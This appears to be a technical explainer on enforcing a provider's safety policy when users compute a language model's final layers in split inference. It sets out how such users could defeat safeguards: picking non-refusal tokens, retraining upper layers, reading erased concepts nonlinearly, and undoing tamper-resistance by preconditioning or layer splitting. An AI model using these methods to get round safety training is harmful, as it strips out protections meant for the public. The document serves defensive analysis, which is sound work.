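# Enforcing a provider's safety policies when users run a language model's final layers

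## How a model is split between provider and user, and what each side controls

Split inference runs one language model across two parties' machines, with each party computing some of the layers and the two passing intermediate results over a network. Engineers developed it mostly so that people could use a large model without buying the hardware for it or sending private text to someone else's server. It also changes who can enforce a safety policy, the rules about what the model may help with. A provider that runs the whole model on its own machines controls every step from question to answer. If the user computes the final layers, the last steps happen on a machine the provider does not control, and the user can alter them.

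The *provider* owns the model, sets the policy and computes the lower layers, which are nearest the input. The *user*, whom the provider has no particular reason to trust, computes the upper layers. The *cut* is the layer boundary where the provider's computation ends and the user's begins. Papers on the subject usually call the provider the "server" and the user the "client".

### How a transformer produces text

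Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard design for large models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix converts each token number into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier token positions into later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) depict this as one stream per token, with attention moving information between streams. A token's *hidden state* at a layer is the vector that the layer outputs for it.

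In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) write the computation of layer $j$ as $h_j = L_j(h_{j-1})$, where $h_0$ holds the embeddings of the text so far. After the last layer, $Q$, the model multiplies $h_Q$ by an output matrix $E_2$, which has one column for every vocabulary entry. The result, $P = h_Q E_2$, contains a score, or logit, for each token that might come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

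At that point the network's computation is finished, and a separate step called sampling chooses the next token. The program takes the top-scoring token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for all". The model gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, the program picks "the", and the longer phrase goes back into the model as input. The loop runs until the program picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

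Reprocessing the whole text for each new token would be slow, so each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, which attention reuses. After one full pass over the prompt, the layers only have to process the newest token at each step.

### Which layers the user can hold

A layer needs only the hidden states from the layers below it, so a model can be split at any layer boundary. In split inference, one party runs the model up to such a boundary and sends the hidden states to the other, which runs the remaining layers. There are three ways to divide the layers between the two parties.

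| Layers the user holds | What the provider receives | What the user receives | Who picks each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden states | The chosen tokens | Provider |
| Last | The prompt as text, then each token the user reports | Hidden states for every position | User |
| First and last (head-body-tail split) | Hidden states only | Hidden states for every position | User |

Meta's *How an online gifting site is using Llama* (2024) describes a commercial system of the first kind. Untukmu.AI, an Indonesian site that recommends gifts, ran the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the customer's own device and the other 31 layers, plus the output layer, on its servers. The customer's personal data stayed on the device. The server still picked every token, so the company could check an answer for safety before releasing it, much as it could if it ran the whole model.

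A safety policy becomes difficult to enforce when the user runs the end of the model, and how much the user runs varies. In *LatticeGen* (2023), a privacy scheme, the server does most of the computation and sends back probabilities, and the user does only the sampling. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the user somewhat more. Volunteers' machines run all the layers of a public model, BLOOM-176B, while the user's machine holds the embeddings, turns the final hidden states into probabilities and picks the token. The user can also run several of the final layers, with the provider running the layers before them. A safety policy is hardest to enforce in this last arrangement.

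The best-studied way to let users run the final layers is the head-body-tail split, in which the user has both ends of the model and the provider has the middle. Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025) offer this split in *VFLAIR-LLM*, a software library for split models, along with one where the user holds only the first layers. They recommend the head-body-tail split when the provider should not see results. In *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026), the provider starts with the complete model and gives the user two light slices: the embedding matrix with the first few layers, and the last few layers with the output matrix. The provider therefore still has a copy of both slices as they were when it handed them over.

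Split learning applies the same division to training. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for the head-body-tail form. The user runs the first layers on its training text and sends the hidden states to the provider, which runs the middle layers and sends back the resulting hidden states. The user then runs the last layers, measures the error against the right answer, and computes gradients, which indicate how each number should change to reduce the error. The user sends the gradient at the upper boundary to the provider, which propagates it back through the middle layers and returns the gradient the user needs to adjust the first layers.

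The provider decides who may change which weights. In Petals, servers compute gradients for users but never update their own layers. In *Just Talk Once* (2026), the server does update its layers, fine-tuning them against target vectors that the user computes locally, without returning its outputs at every step. A provider with a policy to protect would be unwise to allow this, because the user's data would then change the provider's layers. The sensible baseline is to keep the lower layers frozen. The user can still train the layers above the cut, which takes ordinary hidden states from the provider but no gradients.

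### Why split a model at all

Most papers give privacy as the reason for splitting a model this way. *RAC* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at software agents that repeatedly work through long, sensitive documents. Both ends of the model run on the user's machine, so the plain text, the word scores and the agent's calls to other tools stay there. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a working prototype that runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on a local graphics card and the other 28 on a rented cloud machine. Each new token requires one round trip between the two. With a network delay of about 85 milliseconds, the system produced 7.8 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for a chat.

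None of this work covers the threat that a safety policy has to address, which is a user who misbehaves. Cunningham assumes a trusted user and a cloud server that does its job but snoops, and Gu, Ye and Liu assume much the same about the provider.

A more awkward problem is that privacy gives users a good reason to change their layers. A snooping provider with its own copy of the last layers can run its hidden states through them and recover roughly what the user got. Cunningham's privacy analysis therefore requires the local layers to differ from the published ones, for instance through fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues train for this difference directly by adding a loss term that falls as the user's layers and the original layers produce more different outputs from the same hidden states. A provider that required unmodified layers to keep its safety training in place would prevent users from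 making the changes that protect their outputs from the provider.

The user's part of a split model can need much less memory than the whole model. BLOOM-176B takes up 352 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a Petals user needs about 12 gigabytes of RAM. The part of Mistral 7B that Cunningham ran locally fit in 2 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Borzunov and colleagues contrast their system with the usual paid interface, which gives no access to internal states. Their users can read hidden states, insert their own modules between layers, and train and share the results. They say clients "own" the parameters they train. This customization is useful, but a provider enforcing a safety policy has to account for it.

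The remaining reason for splitting a model is that it lets the provider keep most of the weights secret, as Fan and Wang point out. In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much secrecy a few sealed layers can provide, in the closest thing to a prototype of the last-layers arrangement. In their scenario, a vendor installs a model on a customer's premises, seals a few of the bottom layers in protected hardware, and leaves the rest open for the customer to fine-tune. A thief then tries to train a replacement for the sealed part from the model's own outputs. With Llama2-70B, sealing bottom layers held the thief's copy to 21.9% of the original's benchmark scores on average, about the same as sealing the entire model (22.8%). Sealing only the last layer let the copy reach 77.9%. More data barely helped the thief. On the 7-billion-parameter model, going from 51,000 to 500,000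 training examples raised the figure from 25.3% to 25.8%.

This helps the provider only in part. The lower layers seem to be the hard part to replace, so a user who holds only the upper layers probably can't easily rebuild the rest and leave. But Huang and colleagues tested resistance to theft, and customers in their setup could fine-tune the open layers almost as freely as a whole model. A user who stays connected to the provider can therefore fine-tune those layers without stealing the rest.

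The best-known commercial models are not split between provider and user. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that customers use proprietary models such as GPT-4 through the owner's interface and take no part in the computation. The systems that run the final layers on the user's machine are research prototypes, and the models they use already have public weights.

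### A worked example

A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same shape as Mistral 7B, could be split after layer 28. The provider then computes the embeddings and layers 1 to 28. The user computes layers 29 to 32, an eighth of the total, then applies a final rescaling, multiplies the result by the output matrix and picks the next token. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the output matrix adds about 131 million weights to the user's part of the model.

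Each hidden state is 4,096 numbers. At two bytes a number that makes 8,192 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes, for every token that crosses the cut. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens the provider has to send 1,000 hidden states, around 8.2 megabytes, before the user can produce the first word of the answer. The last prompt position alone will not do, because the user's layers contain attention. To handle the newest token, layer 29 needs a key and a value for every earlier position, and it computes those from the hidden states at those positions. Layer 30 needs layer 29's output at every position, and so on up. (If the user held only the output matrix, with no attention above the cut, the newest position would be enough.)

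The user stores the keys and values for their own layers, so the provider sends the hidden state for each position only once. After the prompt, the provider sends one more hidden state per generation step. A 500-token answer requires 499 of these, because the final token doesn't need to be processed. The data sent over the whole conversation totals about 12.3 megabytes.

The user sends back only the ID of the token it picked, a number below 32,000 that fits in two bytes. In the head-body-tail version, the user also embeds the token and runs the model's first layers, then sends a full hidden state instead of the ID.

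Once the hidden states have arrived, the user can keep them permanently, run them through any version of layers 29 to 32, and look at the scores as often as they like without contacting the provider. But the user still needs the provider for every additional token, because each one requires another pass through the provider's 28 layers, whether or not the user has tampered with the last four. The provider can refuse to compute that pass.

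### Where each safeguard runs

Providers enforce a policy with several mechanisms at once, and the cut treats them very differently.

*Refusal training* changes a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, which means there is no separate switch to turn it on or off. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models on local hardware, describes it as a set of learned directions in the hidden states that suppress unsafe output. Some of that computation happens below the cut, and some may happen above it, where the user can retrain the layers. Even an unaltered model refuses only by giving high scores to the tokens of a refusal. Those scores generally produce a refusal when the provider does the sampling, but a user who does the sampling can pick other tokens.

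*Missing knowledge* is another kind of safeguard, in which the provider leaves dangerous material out of the training data or trains the model afterwards to remove it. Nothing has to run when the model is used, so the user has no step to skip. If the lower layers never learned a fact, their hidden states do not contain it, and no change to the upper layers will extract it from them. The user can still add the fact from another source, and if training only hid the material, changes to the upper layers may recover it.

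*Input filters* are separate classifiers that run on the provider's machines and check the prompt before the model processes it. If the user holds only the last layers, these filters work as they do in ordinary service, because the prompt arrives as text. In the head-body-tail split, the provider receives hidden states instead, so a text filter can't work unless the provider can recover the words from them.

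*Output filters*, which check the answer, are weakened most. They work only if the provider produces the final text and can hold it back. When the user runs the last layers, the provider learns of each token only after the user has it. A filter could stop the next token, but it cannot recall the previous ones. The text the user reports can also differ from the text they keep. LatticeGen relies on this gap by having the user send the server several tokens at each step, only one of them real, without revealing which. In the head-body-tail version, no text reaches the provider at all.

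*Activation probes* are small classifiers that detect signs of a harmful request or answer in the hidden states. The provider can run a probe on any layer it computes, and the user cannot switch it off. In the worked example, these are layers 1 to 28. In the head-body-tail version, they are only the middle layers, because the user runs the first few as well as the last. To use a probe trained on layers 29 to 32, the provider would have to run its own copy of those layers, which takes extra computation, and the probe would measure the original layers even if the user had changed theirs.

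*Account sanctions*, such as warnings, suspensions and bans, apply to the customer, not the model. The provider controls them wherever the cut lies, and they are effective in a split system because the user needs the provider for every token. Without output filters, the provider has to base them on the prompt, the tokens the user chooses to report, or the hidden states below the cut.

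## What mathematics says about safeguards below the cut

The provider's layers $f$ map the text so far, $x$, to the hidden states that cross the cut, $h = f(x)$. The user then applies some function $g$ to get $g(h)$. The provider chooses $f$ but not $g$, so a safeguard built into $f$ is a guarantee only if harm stays below a bound for every $g$ in a stated class. Showing that the original upper layers refuse a request checks only one $g$, the one a misbehaving user is least likely to run.

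The table lists four classes of user, each able to do everything the classes above it can. The right-hand column uses the 32-layer model split after layer 28.

| What the user may choose | In the 32-layer example |
|---|---|
| Own sampling rule | Runs layers 29 to 32 and the output matrix unchanged, then picks any token from the scores |
| Own linear readout | Can also fit a new matrix to the hidden states, in place of the output matrix |
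| Retrained upper layers | Can also train layers 29 to 32 |
| Any network, with its own knowledge | Can swap those layers for any model at all, and bring in outside documents and data |

The definition needs an adjustment before it is any use. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a user who controls the sampling can spell out any text whatsoever, including a dangerous document they already own. The provider contributed nothing to that. What matters is the extra harm that the hidden states make possible:

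$$\max_{g \in G} \; \text{harm}\big(g(f(x))\big) - B \;\le\; \beta$$

Here $G$ is the class of user, $B$ is the harm the same user could do without the provider, and $\beta$ is the bound. The user also chooses $x$, both at the start and with every token they send back, so the bound has to hold over whole conversations.

### Information and effort

The oldest relevant result is the data-processing inequality. No computation on $X$ can increase the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states this as $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$.

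To apply this to a split model, let $Y$ be a fact the user wants and lacks, such as a missing step in a dangerous procedure. Let $\theta$ be the provider's weights, which the user cannot see. For a fixed prompt, $h$ depends only on $\theta$, and the user's output depends only on $h$, so

$$I(g(h);Y) \le I(h;Y) \le I(\theta;Y).$$

This bound formalizes the missing-knowledge safeguard. When the weights contain no information about $Y$, the right-hand side is zero. The upper layers may also contain facts, and the provider has to count any it handed over. A user who starts with knowledge $K$ can gain at most $I(\theta;Y \mid K)$, which is what the weights add to what the user already knew. This is the only limit in this section that holds against all four classes of user, however many prompts they send.

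The inequality is an upper bound, and its right-hand side is large for a capable model trained on most of the internet, so it does not show that anything is missing from $h$. It also measures information without accounting for the computation needed to extract it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry identical information in this sense, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other, but only the plain text is useful to a reader.

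Their alternative measures information relative to a class $V$ of predictors:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

The term $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise (negative log-probability) that any predictor in $V$ can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the same quantity without $X$. Enlarging $V$ gives the user more predictors to choose from, so it never raises either term. A limit on how well retrained upper layers can predict $Y$ therefore also applies to linear readouts, but the reverse does not hold.

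Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow under computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. For example, learning from embeddings is easier than learning from raw word sequences. This is a problem for the provider because its 28 layers turn a question into a state from which four more layers can write a fluent answer, so much of the work of answering is done before the user begins.

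### The hidden states still contain the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that an ordinary transformer is injective with probability one over the random starting weights, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. Training the lower layers to discard whatever distinguishes a harmful request will therefore almost never send all such requests to exactly the same "refuse" state.

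The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and context length. Its components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The starting weights must be drawn from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. They then show that a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure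 zero, so training does not create collisions either. Because the final state is a function of the hidden states at any earlier layer, the full set of states at the cut must differ too. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last-token state at each layer separately.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, in six trained models and found no collisions, as the theorem predicts. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and the closest pair at the middle layer of Mistral 7B was 0.187 apart.

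They also tested whether the prompt could be recovered in practice. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers tokens from left to right, which works because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and a tenth of the prompts were random strings. Trying candidate tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position and the ability to run the layers that produced them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of GPT-2, also distinguishes injectivity, which ensures a single correct answer, from the difficulty of computing that answer.

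The request is still in the hidden states, whatever refusal training did below the cut. Recovering the prompt from those states matters little when the user holds only the last layers, since the user wrote it. In the head-body-tail split, recovery could help the provider, which might reconstruct the text from the states it receives if the user hasn't changed the first layers.

The proof has exceptions. Two tokens with identical embeddings would collide, and von Strauss notes that the proof doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training. Rounding the hidden states can also merge prompts, but only if it moves them by at least half the smallest distance between them. For Mistral 7B's middle layer, with 4,096 numbers per state, a rounding step below about 0.003 would certainly keep the 100,000 test prompts apart. In von Strauss's own tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, rounding activations to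 8 bits caused no collisions and rounding to 4 bits caused a few. None of this helps a provider much, because rounding blurs harmless prompts along with harmful ones.

A provider can also use a classifier as a deliberate gate. If the classifier flags a prompt and the provider sends back a fixed vector, or nothing, no $g$ can extract anything from that response. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only plain transformer layers. The gate is exactly as accurate as the classifier, so it does nothing about the prompts the classifier misses.

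For those prompts, injectivity means that a function of $h$ can reproduce any mapping $t$ from prompts to answers. Since $f$ can be inverted on its own outputs, $g(h) = t(f^{-1}(h))$ produces exactly those answers. *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation* (2020) gives a version for trainable networks, and *Learning Neural Operators on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023) restates its condition: a network family that can approximate any continuous function keeps that ability when its inputs first pass through a fixed feature map, provided the map is continuous and injective. Being able to retrain only the upper layers therefore doesn't limit the user in principle, if the user makes those layers big enough.

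This is less alarming than it sounds, because the same user could have computed $t(x)$ directly from the prompt, and the argument doesn't show how to find $t$ or how hard finding it would be. But the argument does imply that, for any prompt the provider agrees to process, a real limit must come from either the difficulty of computing a useful $g$ or knowledge that the provider's weights do not contain.

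A safeguard can reasonably rely on being computationally hard to break, as modern cryptography does. But encryption separates people who have the key from people who don't. In a split model, the hidden states must be easy for the same user to read for ordinary questions and hard to read for dangerous ones.

Adding noise to the hidden states is an obvious way to try to make attacks harder. The closest evidence comes from research on hiding a prompt from someone who sees a hidden state, which is a privacy problem, so it applies here only by analogy. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise and found none that kept both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy. On Mistral 7B, one noise design cut an attacker's success at picking out the right prompt to 7%, while other noise with the same effect on the model's predictions left it at 93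 to 95%. But when the attacker knew the shape of the noise, success rose to 100%.

### Erasing a concept from the hidden states

Mathematical results come much closer to a guarantee against weak readers. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows how to remove a labelled concept from a set of vectors so that no linear predictor can find it. In principle, a provider could label prompts by whether they concern pathogens, for example, and erase that label from $h$.

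Belrose and colleagues aim for *linear guardedness*. Vectors $h$ linearly guard a label $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ from $h$ does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average vector or, equivalently, when every coordinate of $h$ has zero covariance with the label. Under a convex loss, replacing each vector with its class average never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If the class averages are all equal, the predictor then outputs a constant, so it could not have done better than the best constant guess on the original vectors.

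The eraser that achieves this with the smallest average change to the vectors is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula finds the part of $h$ that carries the concept linearly and subtracts it. In a test on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model, logistic regression could no longer guess a person's gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

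For a split model, the guarantee covers only a linear predictor applied directly to $h$. A user who first runs layers 29 to 32, even unmodified, has applied a nonlinear function, so the theorem doesn't cover a linear readout after that point. Belrose and colleagues address this by refitting the eraser at every layer, but the provider can do that only up to the cut. Erasing at every layer can also degrade the model. Doing so for part-of-speech information raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, though grammar is an extreme case and erasing a narrower concept might do far less damage.

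The restriction to convex losses also matters. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when both classes have the same average. Suppose a score is always 0 for harmless prompts, while for harmful ones it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 the rest. Both averages are zero, so the score satisfies linear guardedness, but a threshold at 0.5 catches three quarters of the harmful prompts with no false alarms.

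Nonlinear readers can do better still. Take four equally likely points, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and label each with the sign of the product of its coordinates. A linear predictor has the form $a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$. The label averages zero and has zero covariance with each coordinate, so all the cross terms in the squared loss vanish and the expected loss is

$$1 + a^2 + b_1^2 + b_2^2.$$

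The minimum is 1, reached by the constant guess $a = b_1 = b_2 = 0$. Both classes have their mean at the origin, so LEACE has nothing to remove and returns the points unchanged. But the product $x_1 x_2$ always gives the correct label.

| Point | Label | Best linear prediction | $\lvert x_1 + x_2 \rvert - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,-1)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $(-1,1)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
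| $(-1,-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A reader needs little nonlinearity to recover the concept. A network with two hidden units can compute the last column, and each feed-forward part in the user's layers has thousands. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can hide a concept from a general nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

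The alternative is to train the network itself to hide the concept, without a formula or a guarantee. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested this on small image and text classifiers. They use the term overlearning for when a network trained for one simple task also learns others. A network trained only to predict gender from face photographs also encoded race. A second network that read the first one's last layer predicted race correctly 62.2% of the time, against 42.5% for always predicting the most common group.

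Song and Shmatikov then censored the representation by training the main network against an opponent that tried to infer race, which lowered the accuracy of the guesses to 53.3%. When they trained a converter to map the censored vectors back towards uncensored ones, accuracy rose to 59.4%, recovering most of what had been lost. An earlier study had reported much better results for this kind of censoring. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to that study's attacker, a logistic regression, which is a linear readout.

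Some of their results are better for the defender. On photographs of places, a different censoring method based on mutual information cut recognition of the exact scene type from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% baseline, and lowered performance on the main task of telling indoors from outdoors by only 1.6 points. The converter recovered almost nothing. But the same method reduced a face-identification network's accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6%. How much censoring harms the main task seems to depend on how far that task relies on the features one wants to hide. This is discouraging for language models, because their main task covers almost everything.

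Song and Shmatikov also censored individual layers of a gender classifier and then tried to repurpose the network to recognise people. If one layer was censored, an attacker could often build on another. Splitting the model partly prevents this, since the user never sees anything below the cut. With moderate censoring of the first layer, the repurposed networks did worse than networks trained from scratch, and accuracy on gender fell by 4.5 points. Somewhat stronger censoring lowered it by 45 points.

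Networks trained on faces of a single race still encoded race almost as well as the baseline (60.8 to 62.0%). This matters for safety policies because every censoring method needs a list of attributes and examples of each, so a provider could erase only the dangers it had thought of.

### Making retraining slow

If the information has to stay in $h$, the provider can still try to make it slow to exploit. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea cleanly in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They study an attacker who takes a frozen linear feature extractor $\theta$ and trains a linear classifier $w$ on top of it, using gradient descent on squared error to fit harmful data $X$ with target answers $Y$. This attacker is the "own linear readout" user, restricted to one training method.

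The speed of gradient descent depends on the curvature of the error, described here by the matrix $\theta^\top X^\top X \theta$. Its *condition number* $\kappa$ is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A large $\kappa$ means the error surface is a long, narrow valley, where steps small enough to be stable across the valley make little progress along it. After $t$ steps,

$$\lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^* \rVert^2,$$

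where $w^*$ is the best classifier. Shrinking the squared distance to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value therefore takes about $\kappa \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is roughly 69 steps when $\kappa = 10$ and 6,900 when $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

Zheng and colleagues count a model as immunized if it meets three conditions:

- On the harmful task, $\kappa$ is much larger with the feature extractor than on the raw data.
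- On the legitimate task, $\kappa$ is no larger than on the raw data.
- Performance on the legitimate task stays about as good as before.

Meeting all three is not always possible, depending on the angles between the main directions of variation in the two datasets. If these directions line up perfectly, no $\theta$ can slow one task without slowing the other. This is a concern for language models because harmful and harmless requests use mostly the same language.

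In the experiments, the "harmful" tasks were harmless stand-ins. On a house-price dataset, the method multiplied $\kappa$ by 19 for the task it was meant to block and cut it to about a twentieth for the other. It also succeeded on all 90 pairs of handwritten-digit tasks. The theory does not cover deep networks, and the effect on them was smaller. When the blocked task was recognising car models, $\kappa$ rose 2.4-fold for ResNet18, an image network, and the network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. For a vision transformer, $\kappa$ rose 7.9-fold with no loss of accuracy. If the step formula roughly holds for deep networks, a 2.4-fold rise means about 2.4 times as many steps, which would deter hardly anyone.

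The bigger problem, at least in the linear case, is that nobody has to use gradient descent. Least squares has a closed-form answer,

$$w^* = (\theta^\top X^\top X \theta)^{-1} \theta^\top X^\top Y,$$

and the user can compute it from the features $X\theta$ that the provider sends, without knowing $\theta$. With 4,096 features this takes seconds on an ordinary computer. The condition number affects only rounding error, and $\kappa = 1{,}000$ costs about three digits out of the sixteen in standard double precision. A user who prefers gradient descent can precondition it, which means rescaling the features so that all directions have equal variance. That brings $\kappa$ down to 1, however large the provider made it.

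Immunization also does not reduce how good the harmful classifier can eventually become. Zheng and colleagues point out that an invertible $\theta$ leaves the best achievable fit on the legitimate task unchanged, and the same algebra applies to the harmful task. A $\theta$ that dropped some directions would substantially worsen the harmful fit, but that is erasure, with the drawbacks described above.

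Deep networks have no closed-form solution, so slowing convergence might work better for them. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested this on language models in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They inflated the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and added layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model answered as before, but ordinary fine-tuning diverged. Three optimizers that adapt to curvature, the nearest practical equivalent of preconditioning, also failed once the inflation was large enough.

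Rosati and colleagues then proved that an informed attacker can undo this whole family of defences. Replacing each affected layer with $k$ layers reduces the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$, so with $M = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$ it falls to 10. Model size increases linearly. The result covers only methods that work by controlling the speed of convergence. Only experiments can settle how well other kinds of tamper-resistant training hold up.

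The theorem is about an attacker who has all the weights, while a user in a split model has only those of the upper layers. If the provider inflates the upper layers before handing them over, the theorem applies directly. If it inflates its own lower layers and cancels the effect before the cut, the user receives the same $h$ as before and notices no difference. The provider's remaining option is to distort $h$ itself, but the user can measure the distortion from the hidden states they receive and probably rescale most of it away before training.

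## Where refusal sits, and whether holding those layers protects it

Splitting a model determines which layers the user can't access. If an aligned model computes its refusals in its middle layers, a cut near the top keeps all of that computation on the provider's machines, and the safety training might survive whatever the user does to the layers above. Researchers have searched for the layers that matter to refusal, and some have then frozen those layers while an attacker trained the rest. None of them used a split model, but the freezing experiments closely approximate that setup.

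These researchers number a model's layers from 0, so in the 32-layer example the provider computes layers 0 to 27 and the user computes layers 28 to 31.

### Finding the layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of an aligned model, which they named the safety layers, is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. To find these layers, they compared the model's internal vectors for malicious and normal questions, layer by layer, and looked for the depth at which the vectors diverge. They then rescaled the weights of candidate layers and counted how often the model rejected harmless questions. Strengthening the layers that drive refusal makes a model reject more harmless questions, so this count helped them determine where the safety layers begin and end.

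*Surgery* (2026), which compares several ways of locating safety in a model, reports that the band of safety layers runs from layer 6 to layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Another method in the comparison, T-Vaccine, measures how strongly harmful training examples pull on the hidden states at each layer, and picks out roughly the first 20 layers. *Surgery* calls the results largely consistent, which overstates the agreement, since a band of seven layers and a band of twenty agree mostly in leaving out the top of the network. But that is the agreement that matters to a provider who plans to give users only the top layers.

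*SLDR* (2026) gives each layer a signed score, because strengthening some layers makes the model refuse more and strengthening others makes it refuse less. A provider would want to know whether any of the layers it hands over suppress refusal.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied part of an aligned model's weights into an unaligned model with the same architecture and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested two pairs of models, one with a 28-layer Qwen design and one based on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. For each of three benchmarks, they kept 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, and they read all the answers themselves.

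Most of the refusal behavior transferred with the feed-forward weights. In the Qwen pair, copying all of them produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, while copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusals the most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches.

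This is less decisive than it sounds. On one benchmark, no single block from the Llama pair produced any refusals, and five of the Qwen pair's seven blocks tied at three each. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting answers that were safe without being refusals, so those two searches are weak evidence about refusal. Layers 8 to 11 also had little effect on their own. Their best result was 10 refusals out of 30, and in a follow-up with 100 prompts on the Qwen pair they produced 13, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23.

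The transplants of larger regions bear more directly on where to cut. These moved attention and feed-forward weights together, except in the last row.

| Weights copied from the aligned model | Qwen pair, refusals out of 30 on each benchmark | Qwen pair, refusals out of 100 | Llama pair, refusals out of 30 on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 24 | 18, 2, 10 |
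| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 44 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All feed-forward weights | 19, 17, 27 | 61 | 21, 4, 17 |

In the Llama pair, the first half of the layers transferred nearly all the refusal that either half could transfer. In the Qwen pair, the second half transferred more, almost twice as much as the first on the larger prompt set. A provider who split the Qwen model in the middle would therefore give users the half that transferred more refusal. The last five layers transferred little in either pair, which favours a split near the final layers.

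However, a block's effect on refusal depends on which other blocks are present, so refusal isn't simply stored in certain layers. Adding the last feed-forward block to a Qwen hybrid that already had the other six lowered its refusals from 24 to 19 on one benchmark, and from 64 to 61 in the follow-up. More importantly for a split model, a transplant tests what is enough to create refusal in a model that lacks it, while an attacker only needs to know what is enough to remove it.

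Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, test whether each feed-forward neuron responds more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They discard neurons that are also active on ordinary tasks and keep about 2,500 of the best, or 0.23% of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B. Their defence holds these neurons at the values they typically take on harmful prompts, so the rest of the network receives a steady signal that the request is harmful. This cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusal) to 2% or less.

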